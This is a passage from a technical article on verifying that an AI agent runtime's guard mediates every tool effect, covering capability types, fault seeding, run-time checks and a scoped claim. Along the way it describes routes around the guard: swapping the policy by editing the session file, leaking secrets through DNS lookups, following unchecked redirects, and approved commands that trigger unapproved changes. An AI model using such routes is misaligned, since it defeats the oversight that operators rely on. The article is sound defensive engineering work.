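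| Route | Operations | A guard call comes first | It checks the operation itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool call | W, N, M | Yes | Yes |
| Resumed session | W, N, M | No | No |
| Sub-agent | W, N, M | Yes | Yes |
| `save_page` | N, W | Yes | No |
| Attached resource | R | No | No |

A developer could instead write a policy rule for `save_page` that covers both the address and the path. But this rule would duplicate the rules for the two inner tools, and someone would have to keep the copies consistent. The guard would also decide before the tool fetches the page, so it could not examine the text the tool would write.

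`resume` has another fault that the graph does not show. The function loads the whole session from disk, including `session.policy`. Anyone who can edit the file can replace the policy along with the pending call, and a new guard call would then apply the attacker's rules. The repaired runtime must load the policy from somewhere that edits to the session file can't affect.

### Making an unchecked call a type error

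Four added guard calls (one in `resume`, one in `attach` and two in `save_page`) would repair today's code but not prevent the next omission. The checked and unchecked types that Zhang and colleagues used for Linux suggest a more durable repair. The developer defines a type, `AuthorizedCall`, that only the guard's module can create, and changes every tool to accept nothing else. The functions containing W, N, M and R move into that module, here called the gate:

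```python
def authorize(session, name, args):
    data = encode(args)                      # fixed bytes, or an error
    target = resolve(name, decode(data))     # directory, address or server
    if not guard(name, decode(data), target, policy_of(session)):
        record("deny", name, data, target)
        raise Denied(name)
    call = AuthorizedCall(new_id(), session, name, data, target)
    record("allow", call)
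    return call

def write_file(call: AuthorizedCall):
    use_once(call, "write_file")             # error if used, or for another tool
    replace_file(call.target, decode(call.data)["text"])
```

The dispatcher becomes `TOOLS[call.name](call)`, and the declared type of `TOOLS` admits only functions that take an `AuthorizedCall`. The type checker can then accept the indirect call without knowing which tool it will reach. The routes change like this:

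```python
dispatch(authorize(session, call.name, call.args))            # run_turn
dispatch(authorize(session, pending.name, pending.args))      # resume
text = fetch(authorize(session, "fetch", {"url": url}))       # save_page
write_file(authorize(session, "write_file", {"path": path, "text": text}))
read_resource(authorize(session, "read_resource", {"uri": uri}))   # attach
```

Sub-agents need no separate fix because `delegate` uses `run_turn`, but the gate must now give the child session its parent's policy. `policy_of` reads policies that the gate holds, which closes the gap in the session file. The runtime never saves an `AuthorizedCall`, so a resumed call is an ordinary request and needs a new decision.

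This design also enforces refusals. Shivakumar and colleagues warned about the mistake of catching the error from a denied call and continuing. If `run_turn` does this, it still has no `AuthorizedCall` to pass to a tool.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing agent runtime that uses a similar idea. It is written in Lean, the language that can also check proofs. When an agent starts, the runtime creates one token for each kind of authority the agent has, such as a set of directories or a list of web hosts. Every function that accesses files, processes, the network or the model requires the matching token, and only the module that defines a token's type can construct one. A tool that calls a file-writing function without the token doesn't compile.

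An L3M token covers a range of actions for a whole session, and the code beneath the tool checks each action against that range again. An `AuthorizedCall` records one decision about one action. This requires a guard decision for each operation, but the policy can then depend on the arguments, and the log has an entry for each effect.

### Binding the arguments and the object

An `AuthorizedCall` is useful only if nothing in it can change after the check. Freezing the record isn't enough in Python, because a frozen record can contain a list that other code can still edit. The gate therefore converts the arguments to bytes once, and both the guard and the tool decode those bytes. If the conversion fails, `authorize` raises an error and the call doesn't run. In the coding-agent hook that Shaw tested, such a failure let large integers skip the policy check.

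The resolved object takes more care, and differs by operation.

For a file, `resolve` opens the parent directory without following links and keeps the handle. The guard checks the directory's real location against the policy, so `notes/../config` doesn't pass as a path under `notes/`. To write, the tool creates a temporary file in that directory and renames it to the final name. Renaming replaces whatever has that name, so the write can't follow a link that another process has put there since the check.

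For a web request, the object is the parsed address. The HTTP library must not follow redirects automatically, because each redirect sends a new request to an address the guard hasn't checked. Instead, the tool returns the redirect, and the new address needs its own `AuthorizedCall`. Looking up a host name is also an effect, since it sends the name to a DNS server, and an agent could put a secret in the name. The gate has to approve the host name before looking it up, then approve the resulting IP address and connect to that same address.

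For MCP, the object is the specific server connection and the tool's name, so `search` on one server is a different object from `search` on another. If a server responds by requesting more input, the message that supplies it contains new data and needs a new decision.

`use_once` prevents code from replaying an approval. A short expiry time would also help, since the policy that allowed an `AuthorizedCall` may no longer be in force after the call has waited in a queue for an hour.

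Binding an approval to more fields would not control what an approved command triggers. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested a token that fixed the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. The token stopped a sub-agent from using an approval given to the main agent, but it did not help when an approved `git commit` command triggered a project script that added a change the user had not meant to commit, because every recorded field still matched. The example runtime avoids this problem because it has no tool that starts programs, but adding one would introduce it.

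### Language features that break the guarantee

The argument depends on the claim that only the gate can create an `AuthorizedCall`. How far a language enforces that varies:

| Language | What protects the type | What breaks the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Only convention, plus a separate type checker | Any code can construct the class, change a frozen field with `object.__setattr__`, or replace `guard` |
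| TypeScript | Private fields, during compilation | The type `any`, type assertions, and callers written in plain JavaScript |
| Go | Private fields | Any package can create an empty value of a public type; the `unsafe` package |
| Rust | Private fields, and ownership rules that can prevent reuse | `unsafe` code, and generated code that can build the type from stored data |
| Lean, as used in L3M | Private constructors and a linter | Unsafe code, new axioms and native implementations, which the linter restricts |

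Google's rules for JavaScript and TypeScript work despite these weaknesses because Wang and colleagues designed the checks so that an evasion looks odd enough for a reviewer to notice. Both type systems are unsound, and the designers do not expect their types to stop a programmer who sets out to evade them.

If the example runtime stays in Python, the type checker, with a linter that rejects suspicious code, can catch an honest mistake by one of its developers. If the runtime loads plug-ins from strangers, the gate has to run in a separate process that holds the credentials and has the only access to files and the network.

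L3M's linter shows what such a rule has to cover. It checks the program after the compiler has expanded it, so renaming a function doesn't hide calls to it. It rejects code that constructs a token outside the token's own module, or that writes a file or starts a process outside a short list of named modules. Eisenach and colleagues say that the build enforces this property but that they have not proved it.

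### Seeding faults to measure the verifier's misses

The type checker, linter and graph search together form a verifier. A clean result means little until someone knows which faults it misses. One way to find out is to add faults deliberately and count how many the verifier reports.

In *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques*, Ami, Kafle and colleagues (2021) tested tools that look for leaks of private data in Android apps. They inserted code that leaked data, ran each tool and investigated the leaks it failed to report. FlowDroid, one of the most widely used, missed 987 of 2,026 leaks. The researchers traced the misses to 13 flaws, several of which concerned code that an app hands to Android to run later. HornDroid, which came with a formal proof of soundness, had three flaws of its own. One made it miss a leak placed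 entirely within `onCreate`, the function that runs when an app's screen starts.

For the example runtime, the developer removes the guard from each of the five routes in four ways:

1. Pass the plain call to the tool.
2. Construct an `AuthorizedCall` outside the gate.
3. Call the library function for the effect directly.
4. Call that function through a name that the program computes while it runs.

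The sub-agent shares `run_turn` with ordinary calls, so a fault on its route alone requires giving `delegate` its own copy of the loop.

This makes 20 faulty versions. The developer has to run each one and confirm that it produces an unguarded effect, since a fault in code that never runs isn't a missed bypass. Ami and colleagues inserted 54,936 leaks in the extended study but could confirm execution for only 8,250 of them.

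The developer also has to repair the runtime before seeding faults. In the original code, the verifier already reports that W is reachable through `resume`. Removing the guard from `run_turn` would add a second unguarded path to W, but a tool that lists unguarded operations would produce the same output. *Text2NGAC* (2026), which uses language models to turn written access rules into a formal policy, had this masking problem. Its verifier missed three seeded faults because they were in a part of the policy that already contained a reported error.

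Suppose the verifier finds 18 of the 20 faults. Its miss rate on those faults is

> 2 / 20 = 10%.

The verifier missed two of 20 hand-picked faults, and that rate may not apply to other faults. Even if the 20 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from about 1% to 32%. The overall rate can also hide differences between kinds of fault. If both missed faults used computed names, the verifier missed two of the five faults of that kind and none of the other 15.

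Uneven results like these are common. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) seeded faults in GPU programs and ran a benchmark's official tests on them. The tests missed 16.9% of 7,384 detectable faults. They missed 9% of the arithmetic faults that people usually seed, but 78.6% of the faults in numerical precision. A developer who had seeded only arithmetic faults would have greatly overestimated the tests.

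Now suppose the developer changes the linter to reject every computed function name outside a short list of exceptions. Finding the two old faults again would show only that the change fits them, so the developer writes 300 new faults of the same kind, and the verifier reports them all. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

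> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 300, p is 0.99%, or about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends 3/n to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without a particular complication. The bound for the verifier covers only direct effects through computed names, not forged approvals or a tool that starts another program.

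The weakest assumption is that the trials are independent. FlowDroid's 987 misses came from only 13 flaws, so whether it found one leak was good evidence of whether it would find similar ones. If the 300 new faults came from 15 templates, and the verifier treated all faults from a template alike, there would be only 15 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 18%. Rerunning the same verifier on the same fault doesn't add a trial.

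The probability that the runtime has an unguarded path depends on both the miss rate and how often its programmers make mistakes like the seeded ones. Seeding can't measure how often they do.

Faults can go into the verifier too. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) distinguishes changing the program under analysis from changing the checker itself. For the example runtime, changing the checker means disabling one linter rule at a time and confirming that at least one seeded fault goes unreported. If none does, the faults don't exercise that rule, and nobody would notice if it stopped working. Shaw made 350 small changes to the policy engines of his own system and the code they share, and 25% of the changed versions that loaded passed every test case. Some of those changes had no effect on behavior, so the share of real faults that the tests missed is smaller.

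### Comparing decisions with effects

The verifier examines only source code, so it can't detect a library that follows redirects despite its settings, or a function replaced at startup. A run-time test covers some of these problems. As in guardscope, the test uses a fixed script in place of the model and gathers evidence of effects from outside the runtime, using kernel events, a test web server and a test MCP server.

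1. Start the runtime and submit a call that the policy must deny. Continue only when the refusal is in the guard's log.
2. Drive each of the five routes with calls that the policy allows and calls that it denies, including unusual arguments such as very large integers. Give every action its own file name or address.
3. Collect the effects, and match each one with a decision.

Let F be the set of observed effects and D the set of "allow" records. The test passes if a one-to-one function m from F into D exists such that, for every effect f,

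> m(f) has the same operation, arguments and object as f, and its time is earlier than the start of f.

An effect with no matching "allow" record means that a call bypassed the guard or ran after the guard denied it. Because m is one-to-one, two effects can't share an approval. An "allow" record without an effect is acceptable, since an approved operation may fail.

Run on the original code, the test would find no record for the resumed call or the attached resource. The two effects of `save_page` would have only one record between them, and it would be for a different operation. The excluded operations also produce kernel events, so the test needs a list containing the session directory and the provider's address to filter those events out.

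The test should not use the gate's `resolve` function to decide which object an effect touched. If that function returns the wrong directory, the decision and the effect would still appear to match. Shaw's system runs two policy engines and stops when their results differ, but five of the seeded faults were in code that both engines used. Both engines returned the same wrong answer, and only an expected result written in advance exposed the fault. In this verification, the tester records the expected file or address for each action before the run.

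A lighter version of the check can stay on in normal use. *Trusted Types* (Kotowicz, 2021) describes a run-time check in browsers that requires functions that can run text as code to accept only values of approved types. Google's compiler checks apply the same rule to source code. In Python, a hook can run whenever a program opens a file or a network connection and raise an error if no `AuthorizedCall` is in use. Hostile code in the same process could disable the hook, but it would catch a library that opens an unexpected connection.

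### A build rule for new routes

The results so far apply to one version of the code. To keep them current, the developer stores a list of the runtime's entry points, registered tools, controlled operations and exemptions. Each build regenerates the list and fails if anything has been added. A reviewer then decides whether the addition is acceptable and updates the stored list.

The rule should allow code outside the gate to import only what is on a permitted list. Importing a new database library then makes the build fail, whereas a list of banned dangerous functions would miss the library's write functions until someone added them.

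Google's experience suggests that such a rule is practical. When the company introduced a new check, it automatically exempted existing violations so that old code still compiled, and reduced the exemptions over time. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of more than a million JavaScript files had an exemption. In the first months of wide adoption, reviewers received fewer than eight exemption requests a week on average. One heavily developed product had ten reported scripting flaws in the year before adoption, two in the year of adoption and one in the year after. These numbers are small and there was no control group, but across the company a growing share of the reported flaws came from old code that did not use the new functions.

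A build rule can't inspect tools that an MCP server adds at run time. These tools all use the function that `mcp_tool` creates, so the source code has no new route. The gate should still confirm that each new entry in `TOOLS` uses that function.

Different changes call for different amounts of work:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any edit | Type checker, linter, graph search and comparison of the route list |
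| New entry point, tool or controlled operation | Also seeded faults and a run-time test for that route |
| Change to the gate, type checker or linter | Also all the seeded faults and the whole run-time test |
| New version of the language or of an HTTP or MCP library | The list of effects and the whole run-time test |
| New tools from an MCP server | The check on `TOOLS` |

Verifier updates belong in the table because repaired flaws can return. FlowDroid's developers accepted a patch for one of the 13 flaws, and tests confirmed that it worked on version 2.0, but version 2.5 missed the same kind of leak again.

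### The written claim

A claim about mediation should make clear what would prove it false. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guard with proofs in Lean, guarantees that the agent can't cause a change that the policy denies, provided that the guard's observations are accurate and every consequential call passes through the guard. Verifying the example runtime means establishing the second condition. L3M's documentation is a good model for the rest of the claim, since it lists what each guarantee depends on and what the developers do not claim. The claim also needs to specify when it should be withdrawn, as Son found when a recount of paths showed that his figure of 100% was wrong.

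With the supposed test results above, and assuming that the run-time test passed, the claim for the invented runtime could read:

> **Claim.** In release 1.0, every file write by a tool, web request, `tools/call` message and `resources/read` message follows an "allow" decision about the same operation, arguments and object.
>
> **Scope.** The claim covers ordinary calls, resumed sessions, sub-agents, `save_page` and attached resources. It excludes requests to the model provider and the runtime's own session files.
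>
> **Assumptions.** No code in the process is trying to evade the gate. No tool starts another program. Tools cannot write to the session directory or the policy. Python, the libraries and the operating system behave as documented.
>
> **Evidence.** The type checker and linter report no errors, and the graph search finds no unguarded path. The verifier found 18 of 20 seeded faults. Both misses used computed names. After a change to the linter, it found all 300 new faults of that kind, which puts the miss rate for that kind below about 1% if the trials were independent. In the run-time test, every effect on the five routes matched one earlier decision, and no denied call took effect.
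>
> **Known gaps.** The evidence does not show that the guard's decisions are right. It does not cover what an MCP server does after receiving a call. Only the run-time test examined the insides of libraries, and only for the actions in its script. The miss rate for other kinds of fault is unknown.
>
> **Events that void the claim.** Any of these voids it until someone repeats the relevant checks:
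>
> - a change to the gate, the verifier or the list of exemptions
> - a new entry point or controlled operation
> - a tool that starts programs, or support for plug-ins
> - a new version of Python or of the HTTP or MCP library
> - any effect, in a test or in use, that has no matching decision
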